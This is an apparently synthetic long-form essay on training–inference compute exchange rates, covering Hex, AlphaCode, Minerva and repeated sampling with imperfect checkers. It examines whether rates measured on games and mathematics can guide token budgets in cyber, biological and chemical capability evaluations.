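# Do training–inference exchange rates measured on games and mathematics hold for cyber, biological and chemical tasks?

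## What an exchange rate is and what it would mean for one to carry over

A language model uses computation in two stages. Training, which produces the model, happens once and takes a very large amount. Inference, which is running the trained model, takes a small amount for each task. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a chip, and often count inference compute in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) puts training at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and a single step of inference at 3 × 10^11 FLOP, so training took as much compute as a trillion such steps.

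More training compute or more inference compute can improve a model's answers. A developer can train a larger model on more text. A user with an existing model can let it reason for longer, have it attempt the task many times and keep the best attempt, or have it search through possible moves before choosing one. Up to a point, one kind of compute can substitute for the other, and the training–inference exchange rate is how much of one replaces a given amount of the other. Researchers state the rate in orders of magnitude (OOMs) because the quantities span so many powers of ten. One OOM is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of 100.

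Most of the measured exchange rates come from board games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can immediately check whether a move won or an answer is right. People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities use cyber, biological and chemical tasks, in which success could help someone cause serious harm. Whether they can apply the measured rates to these tasks depends on what exactly a rate is and which parts of it could carry over.

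### The ratio of two slopes

Let S be a score on some set of tasks, t the base-10 logarithm of training compute and i the base-10 logarithm of inference compute per task. One unit of t or of i is then one OOM. The exchange rate is the slope of the score in i divided by its slope in t:

r = (∂S/∂i) / (∂S/∂t)

Suppose that ten times the training compute adds 10 points to the score and ten times the inference compute adds 7. Then r = 0.7, and one extra OOM of inference compute raises the score as much as 0.7 OOM of extra training compute, a factor of about 5. A developer who trains with one OOM less compute must use 1/0.7, or about 1.4, OOMs more inference compute on every task to keep the same score.

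The formula follows from holding performance constant. A small change in the score is (∂S/∂t)dt + (∂S/∂i)di. Setting this to zero gives dt/di = −r, the slope of a curve joining all combinations of training and inference that give the same score. Economists draw the same kind of curve for capital and labour. Villalobos and Atkinson, who worked for the research institute Epoch AI, drew it for several ways of using compute, called its slope the "efficiency" of the trade, and found that this is usually somewhat below 1.

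Later authors have taken different exchange rates from that report. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) treats the trade as one-for-one, so that doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged (r = 1). Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), combines the report with an earlier study of the board game Hex and concludes that inference must grow by roughly 1,000x to match a 100x increase in training, which gives r of about 0.67. Ord's value is closer to what Villalobos and Atkinson wrote.

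Two choices about what to count can change r by more than this disagreement does. The first is which kind of training to count. Ord's figure concerns pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers to practice problems. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning needs twice as many OOMs as inference for the same gain, so r would be about 2 for that kind of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* disputes the estimate and suggests that the returns to reinforcement learning might be higher.

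The other is the unit of inference. Developers who want the most from a training budget usually enlarge the model and its training data by the same factor. As Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, one more OOM of training then makes the model about 0.5 OOM larger, and each token takes that much more compute to produce. If the example above holds the FLOP spent on each task fixed instead of the number of tokens, the larger model can generate only about a third as many tokens. This cuts its gain from 10 points to 6.5, while ten times the inference still adds 7. The rate therefore rises from 0.7 to 7/6.5, or nearly 1.1, with the same models and the same scores. Anyone who borrows a rate of 0.7 without checking its unit of inference could be off by about half.

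### Why a different score scale is harmless

Tests in different domains use different scales. A game yields a rating, an exam a percentage, and a capture-the-flag task (a contained hacking exercise that a model solves by finding a hidden string) a plain success or failure. This difference alone does not prevent a rate measured in one domain from applying to another. Let g be any increasing function that converts a score S on one scale into a score g(S) on another. By the chain rule, the inference slope becomes g′(S) × ∂S/∂i and the training slope becomes g′(S) × ∂S/∂t. The factor g′(S) cancels when one slope is divided by the other. Curves of equal performance stay the same, because two systems that tie on one scale also tie on the other.

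The cancellation is exact for slopes at a point but only approximate for the large steps measured in practice. If the model in the example starts from a score of 50%, training takes it to 60% and inference to 57%. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures), the inference gain is still 0.70 times the training gain. If the model starts from 85%, training takes it to 95% and inference to 92%, and the ratio in log-odds falls to 0.58. An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring how much more inference the smaller model needs to reach the larger model's score, instead of dividing score gains, because that amount is the same on every scale.

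So r differs between domains only if the two slopes change in different proportions. If a field of chemistry is harder, and ten times the compute adds 5 points through training and 3.5 through inference, r is still 0.7. If it adds 8 points through training and 2 through inference, r is 0.25.

There are reasons to expect unequal changes. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which a system draws many candidate answers and a reward function, standing in for a judge, picks one. In that model, the advantage of drawing more candidates over training on more data shrinks as the task gets harder, and inference is the better use of resources when the judge is good and the task is easy enough. The same effect could plausibly arise in real systems, because a poor judge discards good candidates and so wastes some of the extra attempts, while better training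 improves the candidates themselves.

Changing the mix of tasks is also different from changing the scale. A benchmark of half short questions and half long projects averages over tasks with different exchange rates, and no function g converts its score into the score of a benchmark made only of long projects.

### Why one model's curve does not give a rate

The most common measurement in this area is the inference-scaling curve, which plots one model's performance against the inference compute it is allowed to use. The curve gives the numerator of r but no information about the denominator.

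*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) carefully measures the effect of inference budget but does not give an exchange rate. Its preferred comparison keeps the model, the benchmark and the completed run the same and imposes a lower budget after the fact, so that only the budget varies. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, success rose with both dollars and tokens. On BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security work, runs that spent more did not necessarily do better, and extra budget brought no meaningful improvement. The inference slopes for attack and defence therefore differ a good deal. These results cannot establish whether r also differs, because a domain with a shallow inference slope may have a shallow training slope as well.

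To find the denominator, an evaluator needs at least two models that differ by a known amount of training compute and in as little else as possible. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. Epoch estimates that the larger model took about 9x the training compute of the smaller. Running each model at low and high reasoning effort gives four scores per benchmark. From these, one can compute two training slopes, one at each effort level, and two inference slopes, one for each model.

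The slopes within a pair, each based on only two points, did not agree. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per unit of extra inference as the smaller one, while on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. A single r for a domain is therefore an average over models and budgets, even when measured properly.

Knowing how much the models' training compute differs is the harder condition to meet. Most developers of closed models do not disclose their training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla warns that outside estimates are imprecise enough to affect the result. Suppose two models differ by 10 points, ten times the inference adds 7, and the best estimate of their training ratio is 10x, give or take a factor of three. If the true ratio is 3x, the 10 points came from 0.48 OOM and r is 0.33. If it is 30x, they came from 1.48 OOMs and r is just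 over 1. If the models were released a year apart, the newer one will usually also have better data and methods, and the gains from those look like returns to compute.

Even the numerator can be misread if the tasks vary along with the budget. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* discusses this problem. An AI system that uses twice the tokens on a job twice as long is just doing more work, like a person who works twice the hours on it. Inference scaling, in the sense that matters for r, means using more tokens on the same task to do it better or more reliably. Long network intrusions take more tokens than short exercises for both reasons.

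### Rate, span and shape

Three things could carry over from one domain to another, and some may carry over without the others. The first is the rate itself, r. The second is the span, which is the range of inference compute, in OOMs, over which the exchange works before returns stop. The third is the shape of the inference-scaling curve, meaning whether it is straight or bent on a logarithmic axis, and whether it rises to the top of the scale or levels off well below it.

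Villalobos and Atkinson defined the span as the range over which a trade's marginal rate is better than 6 to 1, their cut-off for efficiency. They expected 1 to 2 OOMs of extra inference to replace about 1 OOM of training for most language tasks, and 2 to 3 OOMs to replace about 2 for tasks with a component of sequential reasoning. Where a program can check solutions with little compute and many attempts can run in parallel, they expected 5 to 6 OOMs to replace 3 to 4. The rates are similar in all three classes, at about 0.5 to 1 OOM of training per OOM of inference, but the span is about four OOMs longer in the last class than in the first. They had seen the last class only in code and formal mathematics and relied on extrapolation for its upper end, but in a footnote they listed hacking among the economically relevant tasks that might belong to it.

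A good exchange rate does not imply a long span, so an evaluator who carries r = 0.7 over from mathematics to biology still has not established how many OOMs it applies to. Ord wrote in 2025 that a model trained on 10^24 FLOP, given 10,000x the inference, might perform like one trained on 10^27, which would require a span of four OOMs. Ruiloba Portilla found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period in the data, and took this as a reason to doubt that the smaller model could reach that performance. However, the number of tokens models could use before levelling off had generally grown over time.

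The shape matters because r is a local quantity. Near the middle of an S-shaped curve, the inference slope is steep and almost constant. Close to a plateau, it falls towards zero, and so does r. Villalobos and Atkinson distinguished cases in which the span stays constant as models grow, cases in which it shrinks because the models are nearing perfect performance, and one possible case, programming with unlimited attempts, in which it grows. A domain where current models are far from perfect might resemble mathematics some years ago more than mathematics now. Redwood Research expects a related pattern in the length of task that a system can manage, with cost growing in proportion to length at first, as it does for a person, and each further gain taking more and more inference beyond some level of difficulty. More capable models extend the range over which cost stays proportional to length.

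### Why evaluators want a rate

An evaluator has to choose a token budget, the most tokens a model may use in one attempt at a task, but an attacker doesn't have to stay within it. Suppose an evaluation allows 1 million tokens per attempt and a determined attacker could afford 100 million, a gap of 2 orders of magnitude. Running every test at the larger budget would cost up to 100 times as much, so it would be convenient to convert the gap into something the evaluator already understands, such as the performance of a model trained on more compute.

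Ord supplied a rule of thumb for this in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay on what the shift towards inference would mean for regulation:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pre-training + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

The attacker uses the same model, so the first term is zero and the second gives 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 OOMs. The model in the attacker's hands should therefore perform like one trained on about 25x the compute. Pre-training compute for language models grew about 5x a year between 2020 and 2024, so on that trend the evaluator would in effect have tested a system two years behind the attacker's. The result is 1 OOM (10x) with r = 0.5 and 2 OOMs (100x) with the one-for-one reading. If returns stop at 10 million tokens, the attacker can use only one of the two OOMs, and the rule gives 0.7 OOMs, or 5x.

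The calculation also requires the evaluator's token budget, which published work often omits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tabulated the stopping rules in published evaluations and found no documented token budget in 42 of 61 entries. Without the budget, the size of the gap is unknown, and the calculation cannot be done even if r is known.

Ord warned that over-reliance on formulas like his could obscure what is new about inference scaling: its benefits depend on the task, users can adjust the amount to the task, and the cost moves from training to use. Users' ability to adjust the amount makes misuse harder to assess, because they can use 1,000x the normal amount of inference on one hard problem and the usual amount on the rest, whereas more training compute raises the cost of everything a model does. In his October 2025 revision of the essay, Ord replaces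 the formula with a range, in which 10x the inference can be worth 3–10x the pre-training and gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. He adds that someone who wants high performance on a small number of tasks, such as acquiring information needed for chemical or biological weapons, is well placed to exploit inference scaling, and he suggests that regulators might rely more on capability tests that assume large inference budgets.

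Ord thinks inference helps most on tasks whose solutions can be objectively verified, as in some mathematics and programming. As rules of thumb, he adds that it helps on tasks people do by slow, methodical reasoning and on tasks that take people a long time, since the time taken shows that a lot of thinking can go into them before the returns diminish.

These heuristics are sensible guides to the numerator of r but not to the denominator, and a task that rewards long thought may reward better training just as much. The gpt-oss comparison suggests this, since the larger model tended to gain more per token on the harder benchmarks, which are roughly the ones where the heuristics would predict a large benefit from inference. Hazardous tasks can also meet one of Ord's conditions and fail another. Breaking into a network takes a skilled person a long time, and success is usually obvious. Developing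 a laboratory protocol also takes a long time, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the protocol works, so generating many protocols quickly doesn't show which ones are good.

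## Board games: the rate measured in Hex

Board-game programs turned thinking time into playing strength long before language models existed. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) traces the history from IBM's Deep Blue, which searched over a hundred million chess positions a second, to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. The paper notes that AlphaGo Zero still played far better with search than when its neural network picked moves alone. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network trained for 2.5 days on eight GPUs had an Elo rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, an average gain of about 320 points per tenfold increase in inference. Because the network's training stayed the same throughout, the result gives an inference slope but no exchange rate.

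The idea that training and inference compute trade at a measurable rate comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which varied both. The experiment used AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and the game of Hex. Hex is a two-player game with no draws, in which players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins.

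### How tree search uses compute

An AlphaZero network takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to look ahead. At each step, the program follows a promising line of moves from the current position, adds one new position (a node) to the end, runs the network on it, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. Later steps favour moves that have done well, along with some that the program has hardly tried. When the node budget runs out, the program plays the move it explored most. With a budget of one node, the network's probabilities decide the move.

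Changing the number of nodes therefore changes the inference compute. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of about 4.1 million FLOP per node for one of Jones's networks, so a 64-node search takes about 0.26 billion FLOP per move and a 512-node search about 2.1 billion.

### What Jones measured

Jones trained about 200 agents with networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using 64-node searches throughout training. When the agents played each other, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes. The Elo scale converts the results into points, and a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. Jones set perfect play, supplied by the Hex program MoHex, at zero, so weaker agents have negative scores. An agent at −500 would win about one game in 19 against a perfect player.

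Except near perfect play, strength rose by roughly 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute. Larger boards needed more compute for the same strength, in a pattern regular enough that Jones could predict performance on large boards from experiments on small ones. Jones measured the exchange rate by comparing agents of equal strength. Ten times the training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum of one search-tree node.

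Since 15x is 1.18 OOMs, r (the OOMs of training that one OOM of inference replaces) is 1/1.18, or about 0.85. Multiplying 0.85 by the training slope of 500 implies a search slope of about 425 Elo per OOM.

Jones also offered a toy model of why more compute wins games. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute then wins two times in three, which corresponds to 400 Elo per OOM. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope as a reference for language-model agents because independent sampling yields exactly that slope. The slope of 500 in Hex gives a player with twice the compute a 70% chance of winning, which is close to the toy model's result. But the toy model treats all compute alike, which would make r equal to 1, so it cannot explain why Jones found 0.85.

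### Why search can replace training

A search takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training takes, yet 15 times more search compute can make up for 10 times less training. Jones's explanation is that search has to optimise only the current board position, while training has to optimise over all the positions the agent might meet. Training therefore improves the network's play in many positions that will never come up in a given game, whereas the work done in a search is discarded after the move.

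This explains why the exchange is possible, and it should apply to any task where a user cares about one hard case. It does not determine the rate, which depends on how efficiently each kind of compute is used.

In AlphaZero, training and inference also use compute for much the same operation. An agent learns by playing itself with search, then adjusting its network to predict the moves the search favored and the results of the games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022), which ran AlphaZero on other games, estimated that it evaluated about 2,000 positions for every learning update. The paper left the updates out of its count of training compute because they used so little by comparison. Training is therefore mostly search, and the network stores the results. Pre-training a language model does not involve this loop of search and learning.

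Reinforcement learning on language models is a closer analogue to AlphaZero, which learns by reinforcement alone, but the rates still differ. Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning on language models was about 2, while Jones's figure for AlphaZero is 0.85. Either Ord's estimate is off or the rate depends on more than the type of training.

### The rate changes with strength

Jones gave one ratio for the whole range. Villalobos and Atkinson reran and extended the Hex experiment in 2023 and found that a single ratio hides a large change. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted the results with a sum of two S-shaped curves, one in training compute C and one in the number of search nodes M:

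Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M)

Here E is a constant and r is the slope of σ₂ divided by the slope of σ₁, so r depends on the agent's position on each curve. The table shows their results and Jones's converted into r.

| Agents | Inference compute | Training compute it replaces | r | Inference needed to replace 10x training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Villalobos and Atkinson) | slightly over 1.6 OOMs | 1 OOM | about 0.6 | 40x |
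| Whole range (Jones) | 1.18 OOMs | 1 OOM | 0.85 | 15x |
| Strong (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 1.1 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs | about 1.45 | 5x |
| Perfect play (Villalobos and Atkinson) | none | none | undefined | no exchange |

Increasing search tenfold is worth about as much as increasing training 4-fold for weak agents and about 28-fold for strong ones. Measured in orders of magnitude, the exchange rate more than doubles from weak to strong agents, even though the game, algorithm and method of measurement are the same.

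The cause is a plateau in training. Larger networks alone could not get much beyond −500 Elo, and further progress required more search. As the training curve flattens, the denominator of r shrinks and r rises. Near a plateau in inference, r instead falls towards zero. A high r may therefore mean that inference works unusually well in a domain or that further training has stopped helping. At perfect play, neither kind of compute can improve performance, and only one combination of the two reaches that level without waste.

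Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example, whose attacker can use 100 times the tested inference budget, applied the Hex rates instead of Ord's rule. With the weak-agent figures, the attacker could use about 1.6 of the 2 OOMs efficiently, for a gain equal to 10x the training compute. With the strong-agent figures, efficient exchange stops after 1.1 OOMs, but the gain is equal to 40x. Ord's rule gave 25x. To choose between the Hex figures, the evaluator would have to know whether the hazardous task resembles the weak-agent or strong-agent part of Hex, which is hard to tell when nobody knows what perfect performance on the task looks like.

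Villalobos and Atkinson also found that two techniques could be combined in Hex, with a total span close to the sum of their separate spans. A developer can train a smaller network for longer, which reduces the compute per node, and can separately change the number of nodes. They regarded this as a special case and expected most pairs of techniques to overlap, but it means a rate measured with one technique can understate what someone combining several could do.

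The fitted curves should be read with some caution. Villalobos and Atkinson took their S-shape from the smoothly broken power law, which joins straight segments on logarithmic axes with adjustable bends. Caballero and colleagues, who proposed the formula, fitted it to one Hex agent's strength against search nodes and found that it predicted the held-out points. However, they acknowledge that with enough segments it can fit any smooth curve, and they could not predict a bend from data that stopped well before it. In their test on four-digit addition, the curve bent at around 415 training examples, and accurate extrapolation needed data from runs with at least 720. If inference behaves similarly, an evaluator whose largest budget lies below a plateau will not be able to predict where the plateau begins.

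### Other games have other slopes

If the rate moves this much within Hex, it would be surprising if it were constant across games, and the little evidence there is concerns only the training slope. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players place pieces and rotate quarters of the board. They measured the exponent α in the relation

playing strength ∝ (training compute)^α

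where playing strength is the quantity whose ratio gives the odds of winning. An exponent of 1 is the toy model's 400 Elo per OOM.

The exponent was 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago, although a player chooses from at most 7 moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros suggested that games might fall into classes that share exponents. Hex would be in a different class, because their formula gave an exponent of about 1.3 when applied to Jones's data. At these exponents, an agent with ten times the training compute of its opponent should win about 95% of games in Hex and about 78% in Connect Four or Pentago.

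They could not explain the difference. The cause may be the games or the networks, since Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider and Neumann and Gros only widened them. If the networks are the cause, the exponent depends on engineering choices as well as on the task, so two laboratories could measure different rates in the same domain.

The exchange rate would differ by the same factor only if search were equally valuable in all three games. If Connect Four gained 425 Elo per order of magnitude of search, as Hex does, its r would be about 1.9. Neumann and Gros varied inference compute in Connect Four, giving fully trained agents of different sizes the same compute per move, so the smallest networks could run up to 100 times as many search steps as the largest. Larger networks still played better up to a certain size, and that size grew with the compute available. The experiment shows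 how to divide a fixed inference budget between a bigger network and a deeper search, but not how much training a bigger budget replaces, because every agent had abundant training.

Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, had a lower exponent of 0.37, and the largest networks scored worse than smaller ones. In 2022, Neumann and Gros suspected a training fault caused by how the program represented the board. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they found the same reversal in Checkers and traced it to the structure of the games. Oware and Checkers games converge on a relatively small set of endings, so late positions, which matter less for strategy, appear very often in the training data. Larger networks got better at these positions and worse at the important early ones.

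The reversal did not occur in Connect Four and Pentago, where games keep branching. Where it does occur, putting extra training compute into too large a network produces a weaker player. Strength in Oware still rose with training compute when the networks were a suitable size, so the training slope, and therefore r, depends on how the developer uses the compute. The reversal is not obvious from a game's rules, since Oware has at most six moves per turn and looks simpler than Pentago.

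### What Hex supplies

Hex suits both training and search in ways few practical tasks can match. The program has a perfect simulator, so a search that looks ten moves ahead reaches exactly the position those moves would produce in play. The rules never change, so the agent can generate unlimited practice games of the same kind as the test games. Retries use only compute, and a search can explore thousands of losing lines before the agent commits to a move. Every game has a clear winner, which gives training an unambiguous signal and lets researchers score the agents without a judge.

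Losing one of these conditions changes r most when the loss affects only training or only inference. For example, a developer might train a model on problems with known answers, while the user's problem has no known answer. Extra attempts at inference then lose much of their value while extra training keeps its value, so r falls. If instead the training data are poor but the user can test each attempt, r rises. AlphaZero uses the same simulator in training and inference, so the Hex results can't be used to estimate the size of either effect.

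Tree search also differs from most of what language models do. The closest parallel that Villalobos and Atkinson found was Tree-of-Thoughts, in which a program searches over alternative chains of reasoning. Its accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of nodes, as in tree search, but they did not derive an exchange rate from it.

Jones warned that the results might be unique to Hex. The later work on Connect Four, Pentago and Oware supports this warning for the training slope, but leaves open whether r itself differs between games. Testing this would take an experiment like Jones's on a second game, varying both training and inference compute.

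## Code and mathematics with many attempts: what a checker changes

Programming and mathematics resemble Hex more than most language-model tasks do, because a computer can test a program or compare an answer with the known one. A user can therefore have the model attempt a problem many times and keep an attempt that works, which is the simplest kind of inference scaling. How much training this replaces depends on the checker, which picks out the working attempt. The checker may be a test suite, a proof assistant (a program that verifies formal proofs), a vote among the attempts, or another model that scores them.

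In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the exchange rate for repeated attempts using 2022 results from DeepMind's AlphaCode and Google's Minerva. AlphaCode wrote programs for programming contests, and Minerva solved mathematics and science problems.

### A million candidates and ten submissions

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained five models with between 300 million and 41 billion parameters. They generated up to a million candidate programs per contest problem with each model and scored the results in two ways. Under pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any of the k candidates passes the hidden tests. Under 10@k, only ten of the k candidates may be submitted, which imitates the penalty for wrong submissions in contests.

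AlphaCode therefore needed a checker of its own to choose its ten submissions. It ran every candidate on the example tests included with each problem, which removed about 99% of them. It then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on extra inputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. With this procedure and a million candidates per problem, the largest model solved 34.2% of the problems in one test set. When Li and colleagues picked the ten submissions at random instead, the solve rate stayed flat however many candidates the model wrote.

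The solve rate rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates under both scores, though the 10@k curve bent down slightly at the largest budgets. It also rose with the logarithm of training compute. Li and colleagues had varied both kinds of compute, so Villalobos and Atkinson could fit a formula to the results and find combinations of training and inference compute that perform equally well. In their formula, accuracy follows an S-curve in inference compute, and the curve is steeper for models with more training. Accuracy climbs to 100% with unlimited submissions, but with only ten it levels off at a height that depends on the model.

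### The same rate over a longer span

The table converts their fits into r and sets them beside their rules of thumb for the three classes of task.

| Case | Training replaced (OOMs) | Inference needed (OOMs) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: most language tasks | about 1 | 1–2 | 0.5–1 |
| Rule of thumb: step-by-step reasoning | about 2 | 2–3 | 0.67–1 |
| Rule of thumb: cheap checks, many parallel attempts | 3–4 | 5–6 | 0.5–0.8 |
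| AlphaCode, unlimited submissions, less-trained models | up to 2 | 3–4 | 0.5–0.67 |
| AlphaCode, unlimited submissions, near-perfect accuracy | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| AlphaCode, ten submissions | 1 | 1.45 | 0.69 |

Unlimited checking makes the span of the trade about four times as long but does not improve its average rate. The rate is 0.5 to 0.8, against 0.69 with ten submissions, and the single summary figure that Villalobos and Atkinson give for easy checking (3 OOMs of training for 6 of inference) is at the bottom of that range. With ten submissions, a factor of 28 in inference can replace a factor of 10 in training, while with unlimited submissions a factor of a million in inference replaces a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in training. The average is no better partly because the long span is defined to continue until the marginal rate has worsened to 6 to 1, and the last part pulls the average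 down.

If an attacker can use 100 times the tested inference budget, the checker hardly matters. With ten submissions, the attacker can use 1.45 of the 2 OOMs, for a gain equivalent to 10x the training compute. With unlimited submissions, the gain is 10x to 22x. If the attacker can use 10,000 times the budget, the gain is still 10x with ten submissions, but between 100x and about 460x with unlimited submissions. Getting the span wrong by a few OOMs is therefore a much larger error than using 0.5 instead of 0.7 for the rate.

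The average of 0.69 also hides a decline in r as the number of candidates grows, which AlphaCode's published scores show. The 9-billion-parameter model took about 17 times the training compute of the 1-billion-parameter one, or 1.22 OOMs, if compute is proportional to parameters times training tokens. With ten submissions from 1,000 candidates, the larger model solved 16.9% of problems. Interpolating between the smaller model's scores, it needed about 8,300 candidates to match this, so r was about 1.3. The larger model reached 22.6% with 10,000 candidates, and the smaller one needed about 260,000 to match it, so r was about 0.9. With 100,000 candidates, the larger model reached 27.1%. The smaller one had only 24.2% after a million and would have needed over ten million to match it even if it had kept gaining at its latest pace, which puts r at 0.6 or below.

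These values of r measure inference by the number of candidates. Each candidate from the smaller model uses about an eighth as much compute as one from the larger model, so r would be higher throughout if measured in FLOP, but it would still decline. It falls here because the ten-submission curve is levelling off, whereas in Hex it rose with strength because extra training had stopped helping.

Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the 6-OOM span because they reached it by extrapolating their formula over twice the range of the data behind it. They also doubted it because Minerva's accuracy on MATH, a set of school-level competition problems, flattened after a certain number of attempts, even when every attempt counted. They thought AlphaCode's accuracy might also flatten with enough candidates, which would invalidate their formula for unlimited submissions.

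*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), the Minerva paper, reports that pass@k could keep improving with more attempts because the gains come from rare correct answers. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva had already reached 84.5% on MATH by 256 attempts, so its curve had little room left to climb. The data can't show whether the curve flattened because the benchmark was nearly exhausted or because more attempts had stopped helping. AlphaCode was far from exhausting its benchmark, so its curve is the better guide to hard tasks, but only over the range that Li and colleagues tested.

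Villalobos and Atkinson also attached conditions to their rules of thumb. Their class of most language tasks excludes those that require specific factual knowledge or very concrete skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. Their class of tasks with easily checked solutions requires that failures have only minor consequences, and they expected it to cover only tasks with a concrete goal in a formal system.

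### Why the checker affects the span

A simple formula explains most of this. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a perfect checker recognizes any success. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of solving the problem is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts and 63% in 100. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses this quantity, pass@k, and notes that it equals the success rate from picking the best of k attempts with a perfect checker.

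For small p, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−np), which depends only on the product of n and p. A model with one-tenth the p needs ten times as many attempts to do equally well. So if ten times the training compute multiplies p by a factor c, the less-trained model needs c times the attempts, and

r = 1 / log₁₀(c)

With c = 10, r is 1, and with c = 100, r is 0.5. The expression has no term for the checker, which has to be good enough for n attempts to count as n chances. Beyond that, r depends on how much training raises the odds that a single attempt succeeds.

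The curves in the AlphaCode results are long and nearly straight because they mix many problems whose values of p differ by several OOMs, so each tenfold increase in attempts brings a new group of problems within reach. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* derives the same straight line on a logarithmic axis from a more elaborate model of reasoning. On a single problem with p = 1% per attempt, the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% between about 10 and 230 attempts, only 1.3 OOMs. A benchmark of equally hard problems would therefore give a short, steep curve even with a perfect checker.

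Whether r stays constant as the target score rises depends on whether training multiplies p by the same factor on every problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from models of several sizes. Within a family of models, the curves of score against attempts had similar slopes and differed mainly by a sideways shift. A larger model therefore needed fewer attempts by about the same factor at every score, which implies a constant r. In the AlphaCode results, larger models had steeper curves, so the smaller model's disadvantage grew as the target score rose, and r fell.

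Results from Brown and colleagues also suggest that r differs between mathematics and code, even with a perfect checker for both. They compared Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at the same total inference FLOP, which allowed the smaller model about nine times as many attempts. The smaller model always solved more problems in MATH and in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The larger model was almost always better on CodeContests, a set of programming problems collected by Li and colleagues. So the extra parameters multiplied p by less than nine in mathematics and by more than nine in contest programming. If the larger model also took about nine times the training compute, r, counted in attempts, was above 1 in mathematics and below 1 in code.

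Two further results limit the exchange that the formula describes. None of the eight Pythia models, which may have seen little code in training, solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts. If p is zero or close to it, no practical amount of inference replaces the missing training. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* found that models did better with many attempts early in fine-tuning, but better with one attempt later in fine-tuning. The later models must have gained on problems they often solved and lost on some they seldom solved. For a user who can make many attempts, the extra training made the model worse, so the denominator of r was negative for that training and there was nothing for inference to replace.

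### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose the checker passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the user submits one of the passed answers at random. With p = 1%, a given attempt is right and passes with probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%, and it is wrong and passes with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95%. Of the answers that pass, the share that are right is

0.9 / (0.9 + 4.95) ≈ 15%

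More attempts raise the chance that at least one answer passes, but they do not change this share, so 15% is a ceiling.

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Imperfect checker, one submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 15% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15% |

For the first few attempts the two columns are close, and so are the rates at which inference replaces training. After a few dozen attempts, the imperfect checker has usually passed an answer, right or wrong, so more inference adds nothing and r is zero. Raising p to 10% through training would lift the ceiling from 15% to 67%. A checker that passed only 0.5% of wrong answers would lift it to 65%, so a better checker can raise the ceiling about as much as a large increase in training.

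The checker's mistakes matter more on harder problems. If one attempt in 10,000 is right, extra attempts keep raising the success rate for about 4 orders of magnitude with a perfect checker. With the imperfect checker, the gains still stop after a few dozen attempts, and the success rate peaks at 0.2%.

A checker that rejected half of all right answers but no wrong ones would only double the number of attempts needed, a loss of 0.3 OOM. The ceiling comes from accepting wrong answers. A user can raise it by actually trying several of the answers that pass. With p = 1%, ten submissions instead of one raise the ceiling from 15% to 81%, which is why AlphaCode did so much better with ten submissions and a rough filter than it could have with one. On the harder problem, ten submissions raise it only from 0.2% to 1.8%.

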